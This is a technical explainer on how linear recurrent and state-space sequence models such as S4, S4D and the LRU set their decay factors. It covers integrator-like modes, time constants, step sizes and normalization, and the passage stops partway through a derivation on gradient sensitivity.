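# Integrator-like modes in linear recurrent and state-space sequence models

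## How a linear recurrence adds up and forgets its input

State-space models and linear recurrent networks are neural networks that process sequences such as text, audio or video. They read one element at a time (in text, a token, which is a word or part of one) and store what they retain of the past in a fixed-length list of numbers called the hidden state. A transformer, the more common design for language models, compares each token with every earlier one, so its total computation grows with the square of the sequence length, while a recurrent model does the same amount of computation for each new token. The current family began in 2021 with S4, the structured state space sequence model. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) followed in 2023, and then the Mamba models, whose recurrence changes with the input.

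A fixed-size state cannot hold everything. In all these models, how long it holds something depends on a multiplication at every step. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the state is a single number.

### One number, updated step by step

Let x be the input and h the state. At each step t the model computes

$$h_t = \lambda\, h_{t-1} + b\, x_t .$$

The input weight b sets how much of the new input enters the state. The decay factor λ sets how much of the old state stays. If the state starts at zero, then after one step it equals b times the first input, after two steps the first input carries a factor λ, after three steps λ², and so on:

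$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \lambda^{k}\, b\, x_{t-k} .$$

So the state is a weighted sum of past inputs, and an input from k steps ago has the weight λᵏb. Each input's contribution to the sum does not depend on the other inputs.

The weights shrink exponentially when λ lies between 0 and 1, and the usual measure of their speed is the time constant τ, the number of steps after which a contribution has fallen to 1/e of its first value, or about 37%. To find it, write the decay as λᵏ = e^(−k/τ). This gives λ = e^(−1/τ), and hence

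$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|} ,$$

where the bars (the magnitude of λ) matter only for negative and complex values. For λ close to 1, τ is very nearly 1/(1 − λ). Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used this conversion to express the memory of trained networks in tokens. Some of their networks judged Yelp reviews with an average length of about 175 words, which makes 175 steps a convenient yardstick.

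| λ | Time constant, in steps | Share of an input left after 175 steps | Level the state settles at under a constant input (b = 1, x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | about one part in 100 million | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% | 100 |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | about 10,000 | 98% | 10,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | none: it keeps growing |

How long the state retains an input depends on how far the eigenvalue is from 1. At 0.99, the state has mostly lost the opening of a review by the end, while at 0.999 it has mostly kept it.

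### Sums, explosions and rotations

When λ = 1, past inputs do not decay, so the state is the exact running sum of the inputs. This makes it an integrator, the discrete counterpart of an integral in calculus. The sum can grow without bound, because a constant nonzero input adds the same amount at every step.

A real λ slightly below 1 gives a leaky integrator, which keeps a slowly fading sum of its inputs. Over stretches much shorter than τ, the leak has little effect. After ten inputs of 1, a perfect integrator holds 10 and one with λ = 0.999 holds 9.955. If the same input continues for much longer than τ, the perfect integrator's sum keeps growing, while the leaky one's levels off because each new input only replaces what has leaked away.

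When the magnitude of λ is above 1, the oldest inputs have the most weight. With λ = 1.01, an input grows almost sixfold after 175 steps and about 21,000-fold after 1,000. Practical designs therefore keep the magnitude of λ at or below 1, as Rochau (2026) points out in a survey of how these models set their decay factors (*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*).

When λ is negative, each contribution to the state flips sign at every step, which the time constant does not capture. At λ = −1 the state loses nothing, so τ is infinite, just as for the perfect integrator. But a constant input of 1 only makes the state alternate between 1 and 0, while an input that alternates between 1 and −1 makes the state grow in magnitude without limit.

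Complex decay factors generalise this flipping. A complex number can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and multiplying it by λ = r·e^(iθ) scales its length by the magnitude r and turns it by the phase θ. If r is below 1, repeated multiplication makes the state spiral towards zero. Numbers with r = 1 form the unit circle, which includes 1 and −1. For example, λ = i turns the state by a quarter turn per step. Under a constant input of 1, the state runs through 1, 1 + i, i and 0, and then starts again, because four successive contributions point in four directions and cancel. If the input is instead the repeating sequence 1, 0, −1, 0, a wave with a period of four steps, each nonzero input points in the same direction as the earlier contributions, which have turned since they were added. The length of the state therefore grows by 1 every two steps.

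The general rule follows from the sum above. Counting from step s at which an input arrived, and pulling the common rotation out in front, one gets

$$h_t = e^{i\theta t} \sum_{s=1}^{t} r^{\,t-s}\, e^{-i\theta s}\, b\, x_s .$$

Apart from the fading factor, the sum is the Fourier coefficient of the input at frequency θ, which measures how much of the input oscillates at that rate. A mode is a component of the state that evolves independently of the others. A rotating mode with r just below 1 accumulates mainly the part of its input that oscillates at its own frequency. Under a constant input of 1, a mode's state settles at a length of 1/|1 − λ|, which is 1,000 for λ = 0.999. A mode with the same r settles at about 16 if it makes one full turn every 100 steps, and at about 0.7, less than a single input, if it makes a quarter turn per step.

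All three of these modes have a time constant of 1,000 steps. A mode retains its input for a long time if its eigenvalue is close to the unit circle, but it keeps a running total only if the eigenvalue is close to 1. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the LRU, plots the difference for modes with a time constant of 20,000 steps, following them for 16,000 steps after a single pulse. Modes with phases from the whole circle oscillated many times over that span, while modes with phases below π/50 oscillated far more slowly.

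### From one mode to many

A hidden state of practical size has many components, and a general linear recurrence mixes them:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t , \qquad y_t = C\,h_t .$$

A, B and C are now matrices and y is the output of the layer. (Most models also pass the current input straight to the output, which involves no memory.)

The mixing is mostly an accident of the coordinates. For almost every square matrix A there is an invertible matrix P such that A = PΛP⁻¹, where Λ has the decay factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Define a new state g = P⁻¹h and multiply the update by P⁻¹ from the left. The result is

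$$g_t = \Lambda\, g_{t-1} + P^{-1}B\,x_t , \qquad y_t = C P\, g_t .$$

Each coordinate of g has its own decay factor λ and evolves independently of the others, so the recurrence splits into scalar recurrences that together produce exactly the same outputs as before. This is the diagonal form, and each coordinate of g is one mode. The decay factors can be complex even when the original model is real. For example, the real matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) rotates the plane by a quarter turn, and its decay factors are i and −i.

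"Almost every" here means that the matrices without a diagonal form have measure zero, as Orvieto and colleagues note, and an arbitrarily small change to the entries makes such a matrix diagonalizable. The exceptions have repeated decay factors. Suppose one component sums the input and a second component sums the first, both with λ = 1. An input of 1 then contributes k to the second component after k steps, and no combination of pure powers λᵏ grows linearly in k. *Learning to Difference* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, gives the general solution, in which a factor that occurs m times can contribute λᵏ multiplied by a polynomial in k of degree up to m − 1.

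Even outside these exceptions, if P is close to non-invertible, the state can grow for a while even though each mode is fading. Rochau's bound on how much of the state carries over allows for this growth because it contains the condition number of P, a measure of how strongly P distorts lengths. Models that learn Λ directly, such as the LRU and the diagonal variants of S4, never form P and so avoid the problem.

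Some models use a different matrix at each step, so a single P has to work for all of them. Rochau applies a classical theorem to this case: such a P exists exactly when each matrix has a diagonal form and any two of them give the same product in either order. S4 (provided its learned matrix has a diagonal form), the LRU and the first three generations of Mamba meet this condition. Two other recent recurrent designs, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, in general do not, so their states have no fixed set of modes that each have one decay factor per step.

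### Input weights, readout weights and the kernel

In diagonal form, with a single input and a single output, a mode n has three numbers: its decay factor λₙ, an input weight bₙ that sets what enters it, and a readout weight cₙ that sets how it affects the output. If one input of 1 arrives and nothing follows, the output k steps later is

$$K_k = \mathrm{Re}\sum_n c_n\, b_n\, \lambda_n^{\,k} .$$

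This response, as a function of k, is the layer's kernel. (Re is the real part, which the model takes because its outputs are real.) *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) uses the same expression for the diagonal model in its experiments. When the decay factors are fixed, the kernel describes the layer completely, because the output is the sum of all past inputs, each multiplied by the kernel's value at that input's distance from the current step.

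The weights matter as much as the decay factors. A mode with λ = 0.999 contributes nothing to the output if either of its weights is zero. Two slow modes can also combine to give a kernel that neither could produce alone. If one mode has λ = 0.999 and cb = 1 and another has λ = 0.998 and cb = −1, their contributions cancel at k = 0, and the kernel then rises to a peak of about 0.25 at around k = 700 before it decays. The layer therefore responds most to the input from about 700 steps ago, although each mode alone is a leaky integrator that gives the newest input the most weight.

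Engineers face the same problem in physical systems. *Latent resonances in oscillator networks* (2026) splits a mode's effect into an input factor, for how strongly the input excites it, and an output factor, for how much of it reaches the output. *On the connection between input-output resonances and internal modes* (2026) proves a stronger result for linear systems in continuous time. A mode that barely decays need not produce a peak in the system's response at any frequency, and a peak can appear with no such mode nearby. The rule that a rotating mode accumulates input at its own frequency therefore holds for the mode itself, but not necessarily for the output of a layer with many modes, and decay factors alone do not determine what a layer computes.

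### The network around the recurrence

A linear recurrence on its own can only form weighted sums, so the models place nonlinear steps between recurrences. In the networks that Orvieto and colleagues trained, which are typical, an encoder turns each input element into a vector of features. Each of the six blocks that follow normalises the features, runs the linear recurrence over them, applies a nonlinear gate at each position separately, and adds the result to the block's input. Information moves between positions only in the recurrence. A slow mode in the fourth block therefore adds up the features computed by the first three blocks rather than the words themselves.

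Making the recurrence linear does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state itself at every step. When Orvieto and colleagues removed that function and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.2% on a task that presents images pixel by pixel, and from 43.9% to 50.4% on ListOps, where the model evaluates nested lists of operations. These are only two tasks from one benchmark, but they show that the nonlinearity inside the recurrence did not improve accuracy there.

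The larger gain is in training speed. With a nonlinear recurrence, a computer has to finish step 999 before it can begin step 1,000. Linear steps can be combined before the earlier ones are finished. If one step maps h to a₁h + u₁ and the next maps h to a₂h + u₂, together they map h to a₂a₁h + (a₂u₁ + u₂), which has the same form. A computer can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, or about 14 rounds per sweep for 16,000 steps. It works for any linear recurrence, but each merger requires a matrix product if the matrices are full and only one multiplication of decay factors per mode if they are diagonal. The LRU trained about eight times as fast as a conventional recurrent network on the image task, and 17 times as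 fast on the benchmark's longest task, which has sequences of 16,000 elements.

### Fixed points and line attractors

Neuroscientists were interested in slow modes long before these models existed, and the vocabulary of attractors comes largely from them and from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when no input arrives. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a single stable fixed point. A direction is marginally stable if a small push along it neither dies away nor grows.

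In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) require every point on a line attractor to be a fixed point that is marginally stable along the line and stable across it. A ball in a long, level gutter behaves this way if there is enough friction to keep it from coasting. If released on the sloping side, it rolls down to the floor. It can rest anywhere along the floor, and a tap along the gutter moves it to a new resting place, so its position is the sum of all the taps.

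Khona and Fiete describe a biological example, the circuit that holds the eyes still. It adds up brief movement commands and keeps the total as a steady level of activity, even in the dark. When experimenters weakened the feedback between its neurons with synaptic blockers, it became a leaky integrator.

*A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) requires only that each fixed point in a continuous attractor be stable, meaning that states that start close to it remain close. A single mode with λ = 1 meets this requirement. The stricter definition also requires nearby states outside the set of fixed points to move toward it.

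Two modes are enough to build a line attractor. If the first mode has λ = 1 and the second has λ = 0.5, a state that starts at (3, 4) and receives no input moves to (3, 2), then (3, 1), and converges to (3, 0). An input that adds 2 to the first mode shifts this limit to (5, 0). The horizontal axis is a line attractor because every point on it is a fixed point and nearby states converge to it.

Lowering the first decay factor to 0.999 shrinks the line of fixed points to the single point h = 0, because a fixed point must satisfy h = λh and λ is no longer 1. But the state moves along the former line by only 0.1% per step, so the difference would be hard to notice over a text of 50 tokens.

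Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors that nonlinear networks had learned through training. In a linear recurrence, a designer can create a slow direction just by setting one number close to 1. Does that make the recurrence's slow modes line attractors by design? And can we tell from the value of such a mode in a trained model what the model has been adding up?

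## How S4 gets long memory from a small step size

S4's decay factors come from a differential equation and a step size Δ. The equation describes a state that fades at a set rate in continuous time, and Δ is the amount of that time that passes from one token to the next. When Δ is small, the state fades very little per token, so its memory spans many tokens. The equation came from earlier work on storing the whole history of a signal in a few numbers.

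### A polynomial fitted to the past

In *HiPPO* (short for high-order polynomial projection operators), Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020) treated that problem as curve fitting. At every moment, the method fits a polynomial of degree below N to the signal so far and keeps only its N coefficients. The best fit depends on how much weight errors at each past time receive. For several choices of these weights, the best coefficients follow a linear differential equation, so a model can update them from the newest input without going back to older inputs.

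LegS, the version that led to S4, gives the whole past equal weight. Its simplest discrete update is

$$c_{k+1} = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}M\right)c_k + \tfrac{1}{k}\,B\,x_k ,$$

with a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector B. If N = 1, both are equal to 1, the polynomial is a constant, and c is the running mean of all inputs. The decay factor is then 1 − 1/k, which is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.999 at step 1,000. It moves towards 1 as the sequence grows.

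Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built S4 on the same matrix but dropped the factor 1/k, so the recurrence is the same at every position. With one coefficient, the state now obeys h′ = −h + x, which is a leaky integrator. In an earlier model, replacing a random matrix with this one had raised accuracy on handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel, from 60% to 98%. But nobody could explain why the matrix still worked without the 1/k.

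Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) explained in *How to Train Your HiPPO* that the state still stores a fit to the entire past, but an error t time units back has weight e^(−t). This memory reaches back one time unit on average, so the matrix gives S4 a long memory only if a time unit contains many tokens.

### From the HiPPO matrix to separate modes

S4's matrix, A = −M, is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2, ..., −N. It can be diagonalized in theory, but a computer can't use the result because the matrix that changes the coordinates has entries of up to about 2^(4N/3). For N = 64, the state size in S4's benchmark runs, that is about 5 × 10²⁵, while double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits. Gu, Goel and Ré instead wrote A as a normal matrix minus a rank-one correction. The normal matrix can be diagonalized without distorting lengths, but the correction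 required a fairly complicated algorithm.

In 2022 Ankit Gupta found that he could delete the correction with little loss of accuracy. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) explained why in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, which also introduced S4D, a diagonal version of S4. They proved that as N grows, deleting the correction and halving the input weights leaves the layer with the same basic responses from which it builds its kernel. This is specific to the HiPPO matrix. When they instead added a random rank-one term to it, the responses changed completely.

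The deletion changes the eigenvalues. The full matrix has real eigenvalues from −1 to −N, while the diagonal version's eigenvalues all have real part −1/2 and differ only in their imaginary parts. So two quite different sets of decay rates can produce almost the same memory.

Gu, Gupta and colleagues compared several simple formulas for the starting rates, with n counting from 0:

$$\begin{aligned}
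\text{S4D-Lin:}\quad & a_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n \\
\text{S4D-Inv:}\quad & a_n = -\tfrac12 + i\,\tfrac{N}{\pi}\left(\tfrac{N}{2n+1}-1\right) \\
\text{S4D-Real:}\quad & a_n = -(n+1)
\end{aligned}$$

S4D-Inv approximates the eigenvalues that remain after the deletion. S4D-Lin uses the evenly spaced frequencies of a Fourier series, and S4D-Real uses the eigenvalues of the original HiPPO matrix. In S4D-Inv and S4D-Lin, complex modes come in conjugate pairs and the model stores one mode from each pair, so a state of size 64 has 32 stored modes.

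### From a continuous rate to a decay factor

A single mode in continuous time obeys h′ = ah + bx. Tokens arrive at separate moments, so one has to decide what the input does in between. The zero-order hold assumes that it keeps its value for a time Δ and then jumps to the next one. Under that assumption the equation has an exact solution:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta a}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{e^{\Delta a}-1}{a}\,b\,x_t .$$

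The decay factor is therefore λ = e^(Δa). Its magnitude is e^(Δ·Re a), its phase is Δ times the imaginary part of a, and the time constant is

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\Delta\,\mathrm{Re}\,a} ,$$

which for a real part of −1/2 comes to 2/Δ steps.

S4 draws its starting step sizes Δ from the range 0.001 to 0.1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the published S4D code does the same by default. Each feature has its own copy of the recurrence with its own Δ, which all the modes in that copy share. Training adjusts Δ, but a trained layer uses the same Δ for every token. With the starting values, an S4D-Lin or S4D-Inv layer has time constants from 20 to 2,000 steps. Gu, Johnson and colleagues give the range as 10 to 1,000 steps because they measure the average reach of the original HiPPO memory, which is 1/Δ.

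| Δ | Magnitude of λ | Time constant, in steps | What an input of 1 adds to mode 0 (b = 1) | Steps per full turn of S4D-Lin mode 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 20 | 0.098 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 200 | 0.010 | 6.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 65 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 20,000 | 0.0001 | 645 |

Orvieto and colleagues stress that Δ affects the input weight as well as the decay, which explains the fourth column. A small step size makes a mode decay slowly and also shrinks each token's contribution. The slowest S4D modes therefore hold something closer to an average of recent inputs than to a sum.

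This scheme cannproduce a perfect integrator, which would need either a rate of exactly zero or Δ = 0, and at Δ = 0 no input enters the state. S4D also stores the real part of each rate in a form that keeps it negative, so training can bring λ close to the unit circle but never onto it. Gu, Gupta and colleagues tried one diagonal matrix whose entries all had zero real part. Its modes oscillated without decaying, and it performed poorly.

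The original S4 used the bilinear rule, λ = (1 + Δa/2)/(1 − Δa/2), instead of the zero-order hold. The two rules agree closely for slow rates. With a = −1/2 and Δ = 0.1, both give λ = 0.9512. They differ for modes that rotate fast. At the same Δ, mode 31 of S4D-Lin has a time constant of 20 steps under the zero-order hold and about 490 under the bilinear rule. In tests with S4D-Inv, the choice of rule changed accuracy by at most about 0.4 points on image and speech classification.

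### Most of the modes rotate

In S4D-Lin, mode n rotates by πnΔ radians per step, so a full turn takes 2/(nΔ) steps. The time constant is 2/Δ steps. Mode n therefore makes n full turns in one time constant, whatever the step size, and only mode 0 does not rotate.

A mode's steady response to a constant input does not depend on Δ, because setting the state equal to its next value in the update above gives h = −bx/a. With b = 1 and a constant input of 1, mode 0 settles at 2, mode 1 at a magnitude of 0.31 and mode 31 at 0.01. Only mode 0 of the 32 is a leaky integrator, and shrinking Δ does not turn the others into integrators. They respond most to the parts of the input that complete one, two or more cycles per time constant. S4D-Inv has no mode with zero frequency, but with N = 64 its two slowest modes settle at magnitudes of about 1.7 and 0.9.

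Such a layer records the shape of its recent input as a set of numbers, much like Fourier coefficients, and the average is only one of them.

### Why the step size sets the memory length

Gu, Johnson and colleagues point out that in all the standard conversions, Δ enters only through the products ΔA and ΔB. Halving Δ therefore has the same effect as halving every rate and every input weight. The matrix A fixes the shape of the possible kernels, and Δ stretches them over more or fewer tokens. Gu, Goel and Ré used this to run a trained speech classifier on recordings at half the original sampling rate, changing only Δ and without retraining. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3%.

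The delay task tests this more directly. A single layer reads 4,000 steps of noise and has to output, at each step, the input from 1,000 steps earlier. Gu, Johnson and colleagues gave the layer a matrix whose kernels cover a window of 2/Δ steps, so in theory Δ = 0.002 should work best. The error at that value was 0.008. It rose to 0.14 when they halved Δ, to 0.13 when they doubled it, and to nearly 0.3 when they changed it fourfold in either direction. Random guessing gives an error of 0.43. With Δ = 0.002, training from seven different starting matrices gave errors between 0.008 and 0.019. The choice of matrix mattered more when they froze it at its starting value, with errors ranging from 0.02 to 0.24.

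On harder tasks, the matrix can determine whether a model learns at all. In Path-X, a model reads an image of 128 × 128 pixels as a sequence of 16,384 steps and must tell whether a path connects two markers. The researchers lowered the range of Δ tenfold, to between 0.0001 and 0.01, which gives S4D time constants of up to 20,000 steps. S4's score rose from 88.1% in the original paper to 96.4%, but the later runs also read the sequence in both directions and used a different gate and learning-rate schedule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Δ. With the same range of Δ, S4D-Inv reached 92.8%, while S4D-Lin did no better than chance. Both started with the same time constants under the zero-order hold, so a mode that lasts long enough is necessary for such a task but not sufficient.

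### Which parts of the starting values matter

Gu, Gupta and colleagues changed the starting rates one piece at a time in small networks of about 100,000 parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for images read pixel by pixel (1,024 steps) and for spoken words read as raw audio (16,000 steps). The last row is relative to S4D-Inv. The other rows are relative to S4D-Lin, which scored 85.1% on the images and 90.7% on the spoken words.

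| Change to the starting rates | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies 100 times lower | −7.3 | −1.9 |
| All frequencies 100 times higher | −7.9 | −4.0 |
| Random frequencies | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Random real parts between −1 and 0 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| S4D-Real | −5.5 | −10.2 |

Performance depended considerably on the scale of the frequencies and little on the exact real parts. In the first row, the most relevant to integrators, the frequencies are 100 times lower, so even mode 31 makes only a third of a turn per time constant and nearly every mode is close to a leaky integrator. This network did worse on both tasks. S4D-Real, which has no rotation, also did worse, but its slowest mode lasts only 1/Δ steps and the rest fade faster, so a shorter memory may partly explain why. The low-frequency result does not isolate the effect of summing either, because modes that barely rotate and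 fade at the same rate are nearly copies of one another. These comparisons used only images, audio and medical signals, in which oscillations carry much of the information, so the results may not hold for text.

Small changes to the formula sometimes had large effects. Replacing 2n + 1 with n + 1 in S4D-Inv lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on images and almost 40 on speech. The results are averages over only two or three runs, so the large drop on speech may mean that some runs failed to train.

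Freezing the rates and input weights lowered S4D-Lin's accuracy by less than a point on images but by 14 points on speech. Gu, Gupta and colleagues suspect that the default step sizes were too large for the audio and that training the rates compensated for this. Their explanation is consistent with the fact that even with the longest time constant in the default range, 2,000 steps, a layer retains only 0.03% of an input after 16,000 steps. They did not test the explanation by lowering Δ.

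### What replaced S4

The S4 and S4D designs are now mainly of historical interest. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced S5, which replaced the separate recurrence for each feature with a single one that takes in all features at once, and reached 98.5% on Path-X. A year later the LRU matched these models without a continuous-time equation. For language, researchers moved on to Mamba and then to designs such as Mamba-2, RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet, which Cao (2026) tries to improve in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*. Mamba kept the formula e^(Δa) but computes a new Δ from every token.

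## How the linear recurrent unit places its eigenvalues, and what this costs

Orvieto and colleagues wanted to know how much of the extensive theory behind S4 a model needs for a long memory. They started from a conventional recurrent network and changed one part at a time until it performed about as well as S4 and its successors. The resulting model, the LRU, has no step size, so its designer chooses the starting decay factors directly.

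### From a random matrix to separate modes

The first change removed the nonlinear function from the state update. The network then reached 72.2% accuracy on sequential CIFAR, the pixel-by-pixel image task, but still did no better than chance on Path-X or on Pathfinder, a smaller version of Path-X with 1,024 pixels.

At this point the recurrence was a full n × n matrix. Orvieto and colleagues set its starting values with Glorot initialization, a standard method that draws each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. As n grows, the eigenvalues of such a matrix spread evenly over the disc of radius 1 in the complex plane (the circular law). The researchers then replaced the matrix with a list of decay factors drawn evenly from that disc. This raised accuracy by 14 points, even though training began with almost the same decay spectrum.

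The table shows the accuracy after each step, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Recurrence | Sequential CIFAR | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance |
| Diagonal, learning real and imaginary parts | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance |
| Diagonal, learning magnitude and phase | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Magnitude always below 1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
| Starting values on a ring | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
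| Normalized input | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 |

Learning magnitude and phase separately lets training change how fast a mode rotates without changing how long it lasts. If the model learns real and imaginary parts instead, both have to change together to do this. The 65.4% accuracy on Pathfinder has a standard error of nine percentage points, so the three runs must have differed widely.

The large gain on Pathfinder came from the next step, which writes the decay factor as

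$$\lambda = \exp(-e^{\nu} + i\theta) .$$

Each eigenvalue's magnitude, exp(−e^ν), is below 1 for every finite ν, so training cannot make a mode explode. The time constant is τ = e^(−ν), so lowering ν by 0.1 lengthens the memory by about 10.5%, whether it was 10 steps or 10,000. A perfect integrator would need ν = −∞, so the LRU, like S4D, can only approximate one.

The finished LRU also reached 94.2% on Path-X. Orvieto and colleagues say it matches S4 and its relatives, which is roughly true. When they ran S4D in their own setup, it scored 2.5 points higher than the LRU on sequential CIFAR and 3.3 points higher on Path-X, but 3 points lower on classifying film reviews. They also split S4's step size into two independent parameters, one for the decay and one for the input, without losing performance. The continuous-time equation therefore seems to matter mainly because it gives good starting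 values and a suitable scale for the input.

### Starting values on a ring

To start with longer memories, Orvieto and colleagues drew the decay factors from a ring between two radii. With u₁ and u₂ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$|\lambda|^2 = r_{\min}^2 + u_1\,(r_{\max}^2 - r_{\min}^2), \qquad \theta = 2\pi u_2 .$$

This spreads the decay factors evenly over the ring's area. Little of a full disc's area is near its edge, so only 2% of modes drawn from it have a magnitude above 0.99, and 0.2% have one above 0.999. In a layer with 384 modes, the size used for sequential CIFAR, that works out to about eight modes above 0.99 and fewer than one above 0.999. A ring from 0.9 to 0.999 puts about 37 of the 384 above 0.99.

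Moving the ring outward helped only when eigenvalue magnitudes were guaranteed to stay below 1. Without that guarantee, and with an inner radius of 0.9, accuracy on sequential CIFAR fell from 87.9% to 81.9% as the outer radius rose from 0.9 to 0.99. With the guarantee, accuracy peaked at 88.1% for an outer radius of 0.99 and fell to 87.5% at 0.999. Normalizing the input as well raised accuracy to 89.0% at both outer radii.

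The best ring depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Radii | Time constants at the start, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, document matching | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 9.5 |
| ListOps | 0 to 0.99 | up to 99.5 |
| Sequential CIFAR, Pathfinder | 0.9 to 0.999 | 9.5 to 1,000 |
| Path-X | 0.999 to 0.9999 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The first row is surprising because judging reviews is the kind of task on which Maheswaranathan and colleagues found approximate line attractors, yet the LRU did best on it when initialized with no slow modes. Training may have lengthened some of the time constants, so the trained model could still have had slow modes.

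### Why the phase has to start small

On Path-X, with eigenvalues initialized in a ring close to the unit circle, the model solved the task only when Orvieto and colleagues both added input normalization and drew the starting phases from 0 to π/10 instead of the whole circle. With neither change, the error started high and accuracy stayed at chance even on the training images. Normalization alone raised accuracy on the training images but left accuracy on new images at chance. Small phases alone also failed.

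When the initial phases cover the whole circle, half of the modes complete a turn in four steps or fewer, so they pick up rapid local oscillations in the sequence of pixels. The task is to decide whether a path connects two markers, which depends on the whole image. Orvieto and colleagues argue that initializing the phases over the full circle biases the model towards local patterns that are irrelevant to the task, and that training cannot undo this bias.

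Smaller phases bring the modes closer to integrators. For a slow mode with a small phase, 1 − λ is approximately 1/τ − iθ, so a constant input of 1 drives the state to a length of about

$$\frac{1}{|1-\lambda|} \approx \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{1+(\theta\tau)^2}} .$$

A mode behaves like a leaky integrator if θτ is well below 1, meaning that it turns by much less than one radian during its time constant. The median time constant on the Path-X ring is about 1,800 steps, so θτ is below 1 only if the phase is below about 0.0006. The starting phases go up to 0.31. A layer of 256 modes therefore has an average of about 0.45 modes with θτ below 1, or roughly one for every two layers.

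This is ten times as many as the whole circle would give, but still very few. Most of the modes in the successful Path-X model began as slow rotators, with a median of one turn every 40 steps. The experiment shows that the model needed slower rotation in this setup, but not that it needed integrators. Orvieto and colleagues did not try small phases on the other tasks. S4 never needed a separate fix, because a small step size shrinks the phases along with the decay.

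### A long memory makes the state large

Normalization was necessary because a mode that forgets slowly accumulates a large state. Suppose that the inputs are white noise, meaning independent random numbers, here with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the input weight is 1. In the expected squared size of the state, the products of different inputs average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}|h_t|^2 = \sum_{k\ge 0} |\lambda|^{2k} = \frac{1}{1-|\lambda|^2} .$$

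With white-noise input and |λ| = 0.999, the variance of the state is about 500 times that of the input, so the state is typically about 22 times as large as a single input. The phase of λ makes no difference, because white noise contains all frequencies equally.

For a whole layer with decay factors drawn evenly from a ring, Orvieto and colleagues derive an average growth in the squared state of

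$$\frac{1}{r_{\max}^2-r_{\min}^2}\,\ln\frac{1-r_{\min}^2}{1-r_{\max}^2} .$$

This comes to 4 for the ListOps ring, 24 for the sequential CIFAR ring and about 1,280 for the Path-X ring, which helps explain why Path-X was the task that needed normalization. The formula also holds for a constant input, but only if the phases cover the whole circle, because most modes then rotate fast enough to cancel the input. With phases between 0 and π/10, a constant input makes the squared state about ten times larger than the formula gives.

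Multiplying each mode's input by √(1 − |λ|²) fixes this by bringing the expected squared state under white noise back to 1. The LRU uses this factor only as a starting value, which training can then adjust. Recomputing it from λ at every training step worked about as well.

At λ = 0.999 the factor is 0.045. A constant input of 1, which would otherwise drive the state to 1,000, now drives it to about 45. In general the level is

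$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}{1-\lambda} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}} \approx \sqrt{2\tau} .$$

A constant input still produces a much larger state than noise does, because the contributions of noise partly cancel. For a constant input, a normalized mode with the same magnitude that rotates once every 100 steps settles at only 0.7. So a steady signal stands out strongly in the few modes that barely rotate.

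In S4D, a small Δ shrinks the input more strongly, so a slow non-rotating mode holds an average. The normalized LRU mode is between an average and a sum, since its response to a constant input grows with the square root of its time constant.

Real inputs are rarely white noise. *Recurrent neural networks* (Zucchet and Orvieto, 2024) extends the calculation to inputs that are correlated over time. If the correlation between inputs k steps apart is 0.9^k, the formula gives an expected squared state of about 9,400 at λ = 0.999, about 19 times the value for white noise. With the LRU's normalization factor, the expected squared state would be about 19 instead of 1. Perfect normalization would require knowing the input's statistics in advance.

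### Small changes in λ have large effects

The older problem with recurrent networks is that gradients vanish or explode. A gradient measures how much the error changes with a parameter, and training uses it to adjust that parameter. In a linear recurrence, a change to the state is multiplied by λᵏ after k steps, so it cannot grow if the magnitude of λ is below 1. Zucchet and Orvieto show that training can be very delicate even then, a problem they call the curse of memory.

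It arises because the model uses the same λ at every step. A longer memory retains the effects of more of these multiplications, so a small change to λ has more chances to alter the state. Let s be the sensitivity of the state to λ, that is, its derivative. Differentiating hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + xₜ gives

$$s_t = \lambda\, s_{t-1} + h_{t-1} .$$

The sensitivity follows the same recurrence as the state, with the state as its input. It is a slowly fading sum of something that is already a slowly fading sum, and so it grows faster than the state as λ approaches the unit circle. Under white noise,

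$$\mathbb{E}|s_t|^2 = \frac{1+|\lambda|^2}{(1-|\lambda|^2)^3} .$$

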